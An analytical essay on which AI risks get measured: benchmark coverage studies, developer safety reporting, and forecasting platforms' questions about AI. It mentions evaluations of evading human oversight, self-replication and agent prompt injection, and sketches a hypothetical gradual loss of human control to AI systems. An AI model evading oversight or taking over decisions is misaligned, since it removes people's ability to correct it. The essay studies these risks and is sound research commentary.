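People who study discrimination, privacy and dependence on chatbots complain that catastrophic risks crowd out harms that are already happening. Much of the record supports them. Britain told its institute to stop focusing on bias, the EU demoted discrimination, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. Researchers who develop new methods often make similar choices. For *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts on how to estimate AI risks. They concentrated on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and parts of loss of control, and openly excluded labour displacement and algorithmic bias. A single workshop can't cover everything, but if enough of them make the same choice, methods for measuring the other risks will stay less developed, and companies can truthfully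 call those risks hard to measure.

Developers reply that a framework is only one part of their safety work. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say they handle less extreme harms through other policies, and laws against discrimination apply whether or not an AI company tests for it. These points are fair, but when a harm falls outside the framework, no published threshold obliges the company to act. Reuel and colleagues also found that developers cover bias less thoroughly than outsiders do.

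The opposite complaint is that everyday harms crowd out catastrophes. China's 31 categories are the best official example. Public benchmarks have the same imbalance. The study Bench-2-CoP found that they contain many questions about bias and false answers but almost none about escaping human control. There is a good reason to give catastrophes priority in tests before release. A court can order a company to stop using a discriminatory hiring tool after its victims complain, but repairing a model that has already helped someone start a pandemic would not stop the pandemic. There are also few past catastrophes to count, so without deliberate testing there may be no evidence about these risks.

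Both complaints assume that including one risk means excluding another. This sometimes happens. Britain explicitly moved its institute's attention from one set of harms to another, much as Crenson's cities ignored dirty air while they pursued industrial growth. But OpenAI added manipulation to its compliance list without removing weapons. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 participants from 11 countries, covers loss of control alongside misinformation, privacy and effects on jobs. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contributed to it. However, a research agenda is easier to agree on than a budget, and including a subject in one doesn't commit anyone to a threshold.

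Manipulation ranks low under both sets of priorities. Its effects are usually too gradual for a list built around sudden disasters, and testing for it is awkward for a government institute because the test can easily look like a political judgment. Although the EU insisted on including manipulation, OpenAI has so far given it a heading but no tiers.

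## What counts of missing questions show

OpenAI's removal of persuasion and the EU's demotion of discrimination are easy to see because both published their old and new lists. Most gaps leave no such record, so researchers find them through coverage studies, which count the questions about each risk in existing tests.

In a coverage study, researchers choose a set of tests and a risk taxonomy (a list that divides possible harms into categories), assign each question to one or more categories, and count the questions in each. Suppose the company that sells the companion chatbot has 100 test questions, of which 60 check for false statements, 30 for insults and 10 for leaks of private information. A researcher whose list includes emotional attachment will find no questions about it. If the list has only two categories, accuracy and harm to users, the same tests look fairly balanced at 60 to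 40, and the count doesn't show that attachment is missing.

### Dangerous capabilities

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked whether the benchmarks that developers usually cite could show that a model complies with the EU's Code of Practice. They read the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks in common use. They chose five of these, leaving out tests of coding and mathematics, and added Humanity's Last Exam to see whether a newer benchmark would do better. The six contain 194,955 questions. MMLU, which draws on academic and professional exams in 57 subjects, supplies 59% of them, and BBQ, a test for social bias, 30%.

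The researchers used the Code's 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as discriminating, as their taxonomy. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions, and five experts labelled a sample of 597 by hand to check the results. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sorters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.79 overall, which is good.

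| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Stating falsehoods (hallucination) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| CBRN weapons | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The table leaves out some smaller categories, and a question can count in more than one row.

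The zeros are believable for these six benchmarks, since there is no reason for a law or biology exam to test whether a model hides its actions from the people supervising it. But the kappa adds little support. A sample of 597 questions would probably contain no examples of such a rare category, so the kappa can't show whether Gemini would recognise one.

The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. The researchers' list of 23 included SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which both OpenAI and Anthropic used, but their final six did not. That makes it less surprising that they found only 17 questions about CBRN weapons. They also left out confidential evaluations by organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, because these aren't part of the standard public evidence about a model. That limit is sensible for a study of public evidence, but it means that somebody may well be asking the questions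 that the six benchmarks lack. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol partly to judge whether it could automate AI research, one of the three capabilities with a count of zero.

Researchers have found some public tests of these risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, sorted 1,188 questions from 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks, including loss of control. They picked the benchmarks they thought gave the clearest evidence about each risk, so their collection doesn't show how common such tests are. They also accept that other experts might sort the questions differently.

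A fairer test of the complaint would look only at benchmarks designed for safety. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) does this for 40 benchmarks that test agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending emails or running code. The benchmarks covered a list of ten risks broadly, but they focused more on outside dangers, such as a malicious user or an instruction planted in a web page, than on dangers from the agent itself. This conclusion is milder than that of Prandi and colleagues, and better supported, because nobody would expect MMLU to cover these risks.

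### Social harms

Reuel and colleagues counted reports instead of questions, and found that social harms were missing. They scored each document from 0 to 3 on seven social impacts. A document scored 0 if it didn't mention the impact, 1 if it mentioned it vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the test. Developers' evaluations averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. All three xAI releases scored 0 on all seven impacts.

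These averages exaggerate how much better outsiders are at reporting. Each developer's release report was scored on all seven subjects and got a 0 for each one it skipped, while outside studies appear to have been scored only on the subjects they addressed, so a third-party study of bias wouldn't lose points for ignoring carbon emissions. About two-thirds of the scores for developers' release reports are zeros, and the published figures imply an average of about 1.7 without them. The researchers also kept only peer-reviewed papers from their main search for outside work, which favours detailed studies. Developers still score lower, but much of the difference comes from subjects they don't mention.

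The changes over time are better evidence, because the researchers scored early and late reports the same way. The four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental reporting, and the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Different companies released models in those two quarters, which could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found that companies reported less than they had for their own earlier releases. Reporting on bias fell less steadily and partly recovered in the last quarter they studied. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its first two Llama models, but only vaguely for the most recent one in the study.

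The least covered category was the labour of the people who label training data and screen out harmful material. Of developers' 186 release reports, 15 (8.06%) mentioned it. No third-party source covered it, and outsiders depend on developers for this information.

The researchers also interviewed ten people about the reasons. One, who works on model design at an American company, said bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority. This person mentioned the political climate and added, "it's something we downplay". Another, who develops evaluations at a company in Canada, called the environment a touchy subject and said, "Companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything."

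Direct evidence of a nondecision is rare, and the remark about bias comes close to it. The employee said "we", admitted something unflattering, and pointed to the political climate instead of an order or a vote, which fits the rule of anticipated reactions. The remark about the environment is weaker evidence because it describes companies in general and could be repeating a common suspicion. It also concerns only what companies publish, and a company that reports nothing about its emissions may still be measuring them.

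Ten interviews can't show how widespread this is. Only five interviewees worked at for-profit companies, and the researchers found all ten through their own contacts and those people's contacts. The interview guide also called for interviewers to show people charts of the trends before asking for an explanation, which may have encouraged interviewees to supply one. Because the interviewees are anonymous, outsiders can't check what they said against a particular company's reports.

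Some of the gaps in reporting are due to the lack of a good method. One interviewee, a university researcher, said that bias depends so much on context that no evaluations exist for it. This is too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both used the bias benchmark BBQ, but there may well be no good test for the kinds of bias that matter in a particular product. An interviewee also pointed out that some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes a model's environmental impact harder to estimate. But this can't fully explain the fall in environmental reporting, because developers used to publish figures. They may also have had a commercial reason to stop, since energy figures can help competitors work out how much computing power went into a model.

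Concern for reputation can also lead companies to test more. Developers reported most consistently on toxic and culturally offensive output, and the same university researcher said that companies focus on toxicity because they worry about their reputation. A chatbot that insults a customer embarrasses its maker whether or not the maker tested for insults, so testing is safer. By contrast, carbon emissions are much less likely to embarrass a company that never publishes them.

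### Risks that nobody has described

Both of these studies start with a list of known harms, so neither can find a risk that nobody has thought of. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), Yu, Engelmann and colleagues approached this problem by reviewing 210 safety benchmarks and sorting them by how much people already knew about the risks they test:

| Kind of risk | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
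|---|---|---|
| Known and understood | A fixed set of prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards | 170 |
| Known but not fully understood | A program that keeps rewriting prompts until one gets past the safeguards | 33 |
| Understood in other fields but overlooked in safety testing | A check on how a model handles data unlike its training data | 5 |
| Unforeseen | A simulation in which several AI agents unexpectedly start to copy each other | 2 |

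By this count, 81% of the benchmarks test only predefined, known risks. A high share is to be expected, because a benchmark is a fixed set of questions, and somebody has to know about a risk before writing questions about it. The last row will also always be nearly empty, because once a test reveals an unforeseen risk, the next benchmark for that risk belongs in the first row.

The way Yu and colleagues collected benchmarks also makes 81% only a rough guide to the whole field. Their search required the word "benchmark" in a paper's title or abstract, so it might have missed a red-teaming exercise in which experts spend a week looking for anything that goes wrong, although that is the kind of work most likely to uncover something new. They also stopped adding benchmarks when new ones no longer revealed new patterns, which is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of benchmark exist but doesn't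 produce a random sample. They describe their exact counts as "indicative trends".

The review does show a mobilization of bias in the benchmark format, which favours risks that someone can describe in advance and put into a prompt. Most of the benchmarks (68%) test only a single exchange with the model, so they can't detect attachment to a chatbot, which builds up over hundreds of conversations.

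### The list decides what can be missing

Taken together, the three studies seem to disagree about what AI tests leave out:

| Study | What it counted | List it used | Main gap it found | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prandi and colleagues | Questions in six public benchmarks | Capabilities and propensities in the EU Code | Evading oversight, self-replication, AI research | Whether other tests cover these |
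| Reuel and colleagues | Developers' reports and outside studies | Seven social impacts | Moderation labour, privacy, the environment | Whether anyone tests for weapons or loss of control |
| Yu and colleagues | Safety benchmarks | Degrees of knowledge about a risk | Unforeseen risks | Which subjects are missing |

A reader who saw only the first row would tell funders to pay for tests of catastrophic risks, and one who saw only the second would recommend work on social harms. Neither study is evidence against the other. Reuel and colleagues looked at the evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and the UK's institute carried out with developers, but excluded them because they cover subjects such as biosecurity. Both studies leave out much of the most serious testing for catastrophic risks.

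They do overlap on bias. Bias has the second-highest number of questions in *Bench-2-CoP*, but 67% of developers' release reports don't mention it. These findings are compatible because the first study counts questions that developers could ask, while the second counts the answers they choose to publish. BBQ alone supplies 96% of the bias questions, and developers don't have to run it or publish their scores.

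How well benchmarks appear to cover a risk depends heavily on which questions are counted under it. Prandi and colleagues measured how well the six benchmarks cover the Code's four main risks. The Code doesn't say which capabilities and propensities belong to which risk, so they decided this themselves. They counted hallucination and bias as parts of harmful manipulation, because a manipulator can use falsehoods and exploit stereotypes. This gave manipulation a coverage rate of 88.2%, but only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, test manipulation itself. Similarly, only 31 of the 844 questions they counted under loss of control test anything other than misalignment with human values, and most of the misalignment questions ask about ethical theories from philosophy exams.

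None of the Code's four risks is discrimination, so the 56,249 questions about bias had to be classified under another category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the four risks barely refer to fundamental rights. A coverage study that uses them relies on the outcome of the dispute over the Code's drafts, but readers can't tell from a table of percentages that there was a dispute.

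Whoever writes a taxonomy therefore decides which gaps other people can find. Reuel and colleagues used a taxonomy whose lead author, Irene Solaiman, also co-wrote their study. They considered other lists and rejected them as too detailed, too general or too narrow, and they left out effects on trust, inequality and the concentration of authority because these depend on how people use a model. These choices are defensible, and every study has to make some. But emotional attachment has no category of its own among the seven social impacts or among the 22 capabilities and propensities in the Code, so neither study would have reported a gap if no company had ever tested for it.

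One remedy is to build the list from recorded incidents. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, reports concerns that taxonomies based on regulation or theory miss failures that occur in real use, and notes that several researchers have started from databases of AI incidents instead. Such a database would include attachment if users or their families reported it. But it contains only past harms that somebody recorded, so it would leave out a catastrophe that has not yet occurred. Counting the same tests against both kinds of list would at least show which gaps depend on the choice of list.

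### Why the number of questions is a poor measure

A large number of questions doesn't make a test thorough, even with a perfect list. MMLU accounts for most of the hallucination questions because the study treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. TruthfulQA contributes only 738, but its questions are designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods. A developer who dropped TruthfulQA and kept MMLU would lose the better test but hardly change the total.

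Extra questions also become less useful as their number grows. If a model gets about half the answers right, 100 independent questions measure its score to within about 10 percentage points, and 10,000 to within about 1. Going from 10,000 questions to 58,000 narrows the error by only about half a point. Researchers who already have BBQ would learn more from 100 questions about a neglected kind of bias than from another 50,000 like those in BBQ. For the same reason, a risk's share of all questions is a poor target, and none of the three studies includes a figure for the right share.

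Sorting errors can also make a topic look covered when it isn't. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very hard questions written by experts, but Gemini labelled 1,852 of its 2,500 questions as tests of a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully. It also assigned 1,852 questions to hallucination and 1,855 to unreliable performance, so it probably routinely attached all three labels to the same questions. Prandi and colleagues, however, take the harmful-use count as a sign that the exam gives harmful use a high priority.

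A count also doesn't show how much a risk matters. Yu and colleagues suggest correcting for this by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests. In a standard test, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 80.6% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, about 0.14% of requests were hateful and 5.9% were sexual. By this estimate, the model would comply with a hateful request about once in 15,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 90. The estimate doesn't account for severity, and complying with a rare request for help with a weapon could do far more damage than complying with either of these. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those include a principled justification for their levels.

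Tests that all count as safety coverage can also rank models differently. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks, and agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover three different kinds of risk, and a model can be good at refusing criminals but easily fooled by a malicious web page. Still, a developer could run any one of the four and truthfully say that it had tested its agent for safety.

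Benchmark authors could make these gaps easier to see by listing what their benchmarks leave out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks. Readers may need such lists. Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard that shows which benchmarks each safety score is based on, and asked 21 people to try it. Twenty said they understood what the score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did not represent.

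## Which AI outcomes forecasting platforms ask about

Forecasters don't need access to a model, so forecasting platforms could cover outcomes that no benchmark or safety evaluation can measure, including harms that build up slowly across a society. One example is a gradual loss of human control without any attack or rebellion. In this scenario, companies, ministries and armies hand a few more decisions to AI systems each year because the systems decide faster and usually better. After 20 years, people still vote and hold board meetings, but they no longer understand the decisions well enough to change them, and little would work if they switched the systems off.

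A government might reasonably want to know how likely a particular AI outcome is. To get a forecast, somebody has to turn that outcome into a question that is lawful, interests enough forecasters or traders, and resolves clearly and soon enough to score.

### Who admits the questions

| Body | Who admits a question | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Elected volunteer moderators; staff and partners for tournaments | Clients and philanthropic grants |
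| Good Judgment Open | Staff, who take suggestions | Clients and sponsors of Good Judgment, a forecasting company |
| Manifold | Any user | Investors and grants; users bet play money |
| Polymarket | The company | Investors, including the owner of the New York Stock Exchange |
| Kalshi | The company, which certifies to its regulator that each contract is lawful | Investors and trading fees |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute | Philanthropies, including Open Philanthropy |
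| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) | Researchers at the same institute | Mainly philanthropies |

Manifold is the most open of these platforms, so its questions are very mixed, and whoever creates a question normally decides how it resolves. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives "Will I go to the gym today?" as an example of Manifold's many personal questions. By contrast, Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* calls for two moderators or administrators to review any highly controversial subject. Good Judgment Open runs a challenge called *Foxes Ask* on topics that its forecasters suggest in a discussion thread, during office hours or through the help desk.

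Users can't create markets on the real-money platforms, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026). The writer used to work for Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. He therefore has a reason to find fault with betting sites, but he publishes his counts.

Sponsors also influence which questions get asked. Metaculus ran a tournament on Chinese AI chips to support research by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, with questions such as whether a Chinese firm would order a large number of domestic chips. Metaculus also offers businesses their own tournaments and private copies of the platform. The Forecasting Research Institute spends most of its money on AI projects, and some of its work for AI companies and government agencies is confidential. Questions that don't appear on any public platform may therefore have been answered in private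 reports.

### A clear answer

Anyone who wants to ask about gradual loss of control on Metaculus has to break it into narrower questions with clear answers, such as whether an AI system will hold a vote on the board of a large American company before 2035, or whether a national parliament will pass a law drafted entirely by an AI system. But both questions could resolve Yes even if people are firmly in charge, or No even if they aren't.

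Metaculus advises against questions that depend on a person or body using particular words, unless the words have a formal definition, because public figures under pressure tend to choose vaguer ones. This advice applies especially to questions that let an authority decide whether humans have lost control, such as whether the United Nations will declare it, because AI systems might be drafting the declaration.

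Detailed criteria can also fail to capture what people wanted to know. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", under rules that counted him as out if anything prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Taken literally, those rules might count even a brief interruption, such as being stuck in a lift for half an hour.

The Forecasting Research Institute also struggled to write a resolvable question about some outcomes. Its 2022 tournament asked 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts about human extinction and about catastrophes that would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In a follow-up project with people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI, the institute wanted a broader definition of existential catastrophe that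 would include a permanent dystopia. Its staff interviewed experts but found no satisfactory way to resolve a question about dystopia, so they settled on extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million.

Under this definition, a world in which eight billion people live comfortably but no longer control anything is not a catastrophe. The definition therefore excludes gradual loss of control, and the reasons are well documented. The institute tried to include such outcomes and consulted some of the worried participants, who agreed to a definition that they thought covered enough of the risk. This makes it much more likely that the institute lacked a valid method for asking about these outcomes than that it wanted to keep them off the agenda. The institute has since said that it wants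 better definitions of an AI takeover for future projects.

### An answer soon enough to score

The institute's definition is precise, but no one can check whether an economy stayed small for a million years. Most forecasting bodies want an answer much sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* invited the public to propose questions for 2026, with prizes of up to $700, and required outcomes that people could check by the end of the year, which is too soon to settle a question about a 20-year process.

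Real-money markets have a financial reason to avoid questions that take decades to resolve. Suppose a market gives a 3% chance that humans lose control by 2050. A trader who thinks the real chance is zero can pay 97 cents now and collect a dollar in 24 years. The return is about 0.13% a year, far less than a savings account usually pays, so the trader has no reason to correct the price unless the platform pays interest. A trader who thinks the chance is 30% can bet the other way, but if humans do lose control, she may not be able to collect or spend the money.

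Some platforms without money at stake ask about the distant future. Metaculus counts forecasts ten or more years ahead among its main interests. Good Judgment Open once asked whether climate change would cause human extinction by 2100 and by 2300 (Good Judgment, *Forecasting climate change and the long term future*, 2022). So the time limit is a choice, although forecasters will never lose points for a careless answer about 2300.

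The 2022 tournament tried to address this by partly rewarding people for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. People who predict others' forecasts well also tend to do well on short-range questions. Nobody knows whether the connection holds for questions about 2100, and the method could reward someone for predicting a mistake that many forecasters share.

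The choice of time horizon can also change what two groups seem to disagree about. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the follow-up project in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024). The worried group put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The institute then asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including AI causing the population to fall by at least half along with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

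The second pair of numbers suggests that the sceptics mostly expect the danger to come later, whereas the first pair alone suggests that they think AI is safe. The institute changed both the outcome and the deadline, but another of its questions helps to separate their effects. When it asked whether more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%. The groups were still far apart, so the longer deadline probably narrowed the gap more than the wider outcome did.

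### Enough people to forecast it

A platform can approve a clear, short-term question and still get no useful answer because nobody takes part. An Asterisk article examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to March 2026, and classed 6,797 of them, or 3.5%, as potentially useful to anyone other than a gambler. Usefulness is a matter of opinion, but the share would probably be low even under a generous definition. Sport accounted for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, while sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together made up more than 80% on Polymarket.

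In 2021 Kalshi tried to serve public health by listing weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccination, much as academics had recommended. The markets attracted an average of $8,000 each, too little to make the prices credible. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one market gave a 3% chance that cases in Germany would exceed a certain level in the last week of December, which they did. According to Asterisk, no hospital system or government agency seems to have used the forecasts. This is fair evidence that such questions are rare because of a lack of interest, not because Kalshi is hostile to the subject.

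A question about gradual loss of control would do even worse. According to an article in Asterisk, a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful probability. A war easily meets that condition, but a slow change in who makes decisions at the tax office produces no headline on any particular day, so nothing prompts many traders to bet at once. This is a nearly pure case of the mobilization of bias, since the question can fail without anyone at the platform objecting to it.

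The questions a platform asks also depend on its users. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counted 38,058 finance markets on Kalshi and 2,648 on Polymarket, and found almost no weather or entertainment markets on Polymarket.

People can also decline to join an unpaid or academic project. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't join the 2022 tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and didn't expect to enjoy the questions. Karger also suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. These absences could have moved the medians in either direction, and it's impossible to tell from the published figures by how much.

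### What the law allows

American law treats a contract that pays out on an event as a derivative, so the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi. Since 2010, the Commodity Exchange Act has let the CFTC block event contracts that it considers contrary to the public interest if they involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that is illegal under federal or state law. A 2011 CFTC rule prohibits exchanges from listing contracts on these subjects.

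Most of the argument since then has been about gaming. In 2024 the CFTC proposed a definition of gaming wide enough to cover elections and sport, and Kalshi won a court case that allowed it to offer election contracts. In early 2026, under a new chairman, the CFTC withdrew the proposal and said it would write new rules. The withdrawal left war, terrorism and assassination in the statute.

Gradual loss of control is not on the statute's list, so Kalshi could probably offer a contract on it. The law is more likely to exclude sudden disasters, such as a terrorist attack with a weapon designed with an AI model's help, or a crime that an AI agent commits by breaking into a bank, although these AI risks would be the easiest to define and the quickest to resolve. An American exchange can therefore offer little on either kind of catastrophe, because the law may exclude contracts on sudden ones, and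 gradual ones are unlikely to produce the prompt, clear answer that a contract needs.

But the law can't explain why other platforms seldom ask about these things. Metaculus, Manifold and Good Judgment Open don't sell real-money contracts, so the statute doesn't cover their questions. Polymarket has an international exchange separate from its American one. When traders want a question about war badly enough, somebody usually finds a way to list it. An Asterisk article found 199 markets on armed conflict across Kalshi and Polymarket that resolved daily or weekly, including one on whether Pakistan would strike India by Friday.

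Political opposition can remove questions quickly, without a new law. In 2003 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would have bet on the economic, political and military condition of eight Middle Eastern countries. On 28 July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as a market in terrorism. They pointed to sample screens on the project's website that showed the assassination of Yasser Arafat as a possible subject for bets. The Pentagon cancelled the project the next day. Robin Hanson, an economist who helped to design it, has maintained that the samples were only illustrative and that most trading would have been on broader measures such as economic growth and political stability.

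This case of agenda power is unusually well documented. The proposal was concrete, and the people who stopped it did so in a day and gave their reasons in public. Their main reason, which many people would accept, was that nobody should profit from a murder. The Pentagon also cancelled forecasts of Jordan's economic growth, to which that reason didn't apply.

### What markets ask about AI now

Commercial markets list questions about AI, many of them about which company is ahead. Asterisk's author found dozens of AI markets, with about $25 million traded on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date. Such markets were still running in November 2026, when DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* put the month's trading on two venues at about $1.95 million.

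These markets use the Arena leaderboard, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026* reproduces rules that name this leaderboard. If two companies remain tied after the other tie-breaks, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins, which favours Google over xAI. Kalshi's weekly markets also use Arena, as did the contract in *Best AI in this week* (2026) from the stockbroking app Robinhood, whose final tie-break favoured the older model.

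The markets therefore depend on whatever questions Arena's visitors type, and those questions can determine which company wins. In late November, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of having the month's best model, and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon was near the top of Arena's text leaderboard. Artificial Analysis ranked the same model third on its own index, behind one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If Polymarket's rules had named that index instead, the favourite would probably have been a different company.

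Platforms may use Arena simply because it is public, it updates often, and an employee can look up the answer in a minute. This makes questions about it easier to resolve clearly than questions about almost any other measure of AI. The Asterisk article objects that experts don't consider votes a credible measure and that a one-week horizon is too short to help anyone choose a supplier.

A few markets cover other topics. In June 2026, Polymarket Explorer's *Will Zai have the best AI model at the end of December* also listed markets on whether Anthropic would restore its Claude Fable 5 model for American customers by certain dates, and on whether Nvidia would be the world's most valuable company at the end of the month. A trader could make money on all of these without considering whether people will stay in control of the models.

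### How wording moves the number

Survey researchers can ask about loss of control directly, because they don't have to determine which answers were correct or find someone to take the other side of a bet. They can also use vague terms, and the answers can change a great deal with the wording.

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and published the results in January 2024. It asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

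An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The date forecast for every job should therefore be the same as the date for every task, or earlier, but it is 69 years later. Expectations about how quickly employers will adopt the machines can't explain the gap, because both questions asked only about what would be feasible. The word "occupation" may make people think of a particular nurse or judge, and of the work she does that nobody has written down as a task. A newspaper could truthfully report either date as what AI researchers expect.

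In the same survey, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group answered a narrower question, about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Its median was 10%, even though the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. Both questions combine extinction and disempowerment, so neither gives a separate figure for the gradual loss of control that the 2022 tournament left out.

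The largest shift came from members of the public. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had recruited several hundred people online and asked them how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. Their median answers, 5% for all causes and 2% for AI, fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The new medians were 1 in 15 million for all causes and 1 in 30 million for AI, and the AI figure was 600,000 times lower than before. People gave their second answers as odds instead of percentages, which may have contributed to the drop.

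Neither format reveals what these people believe. Somebody who says 2% may just mean "unlikely". When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number left, so they may have meant only that the risk was as low as the list allowed. In both cases, whoever designs the answer options strongly influences the result. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may be steadier, but they had seen examples too, since the tournament's briefing on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%.

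LEAP, the institute's expert panel, is more recent and asks its members repeatedly, so it will eventually show who was right. One of its first 18 questions described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of LEAP's members would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The institute's report originally presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that the average expert gave the rapid scenario.

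The probability someone gives to rapid progress can differ widely from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose Ana thinks rapid progress is 20% likely, and expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. Her best answer is 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 10, or 24%. Ben thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely, but he expects the whole panel to recognise it if it happens and 20% to choose "rapid" out of enthusiasm if it doesn't. His best answer is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 20, which is also 24%. Most people filling in a long survey won't do this calculation, and at least one panel member admitted misreading the question. The published average may therefore mix answers to two or three questions.

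After critics pointed this out, the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format by saying that experts may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes. It also argued that the format separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from what that expert thinks colleagues will say, and that the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings. The last point is fair, since the other questions don't depend on this one. But the wording gave the institute an answer it can score instead of the one most readers wanted, and the institute could have got both by asking two questions.

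Another criticism was that no option covered slower progress. Even the slow scenario included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Anyone who expected less still had to choose "slow" as the nearest match, and the range of options may have encouraged people to think of the slow scenario as a minimum. The correction did not change the scenarios.

### Tests of AI forecasters

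Researchers reuse the questions that pass the platforms' filters. To measure how well AI systems forecast, they need thousands of questions with reliable answers, and it is easiest to take them from a platform that has already written them.

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, works partly in this way. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The copier line*. Half come from the platforms Infer, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates the other half from databases on subjects such as armed conflict and share prices. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a count of 6,402 questions from the benchmark's 2024 paper, which shows how much each source favours its own subjects:

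| Source | Questions | Sport | Science and technology | Security and defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 372 | 17% | 18% | 2% |
| Metaculus | 722 | 2% | 24% | 15% |
| Polymarket | 914 | 51% | 2% | 1% |
| ACLED, a conflict database | 3,220 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Half of all the questions came from ACLED, and most of those were about whether conflict in some region would increase over some period. Questions about science and technology, including AI, made up 4% of the total. The share in any one round can differ, because each round takes equal numbers of questions from platforms and databases.

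Paleka and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that a good score on a skewed set of questions carries over to forecasting in general. They acknowledge that a skewed test can still be useful. ImageNet contains many dog breeds, yet models trained on it learned to recognise other things. Skill may carry over less well in forecasting, since a system could do well on ACLED questions by extending recent trends, which wouldn't help it predict an event that has never happened before.

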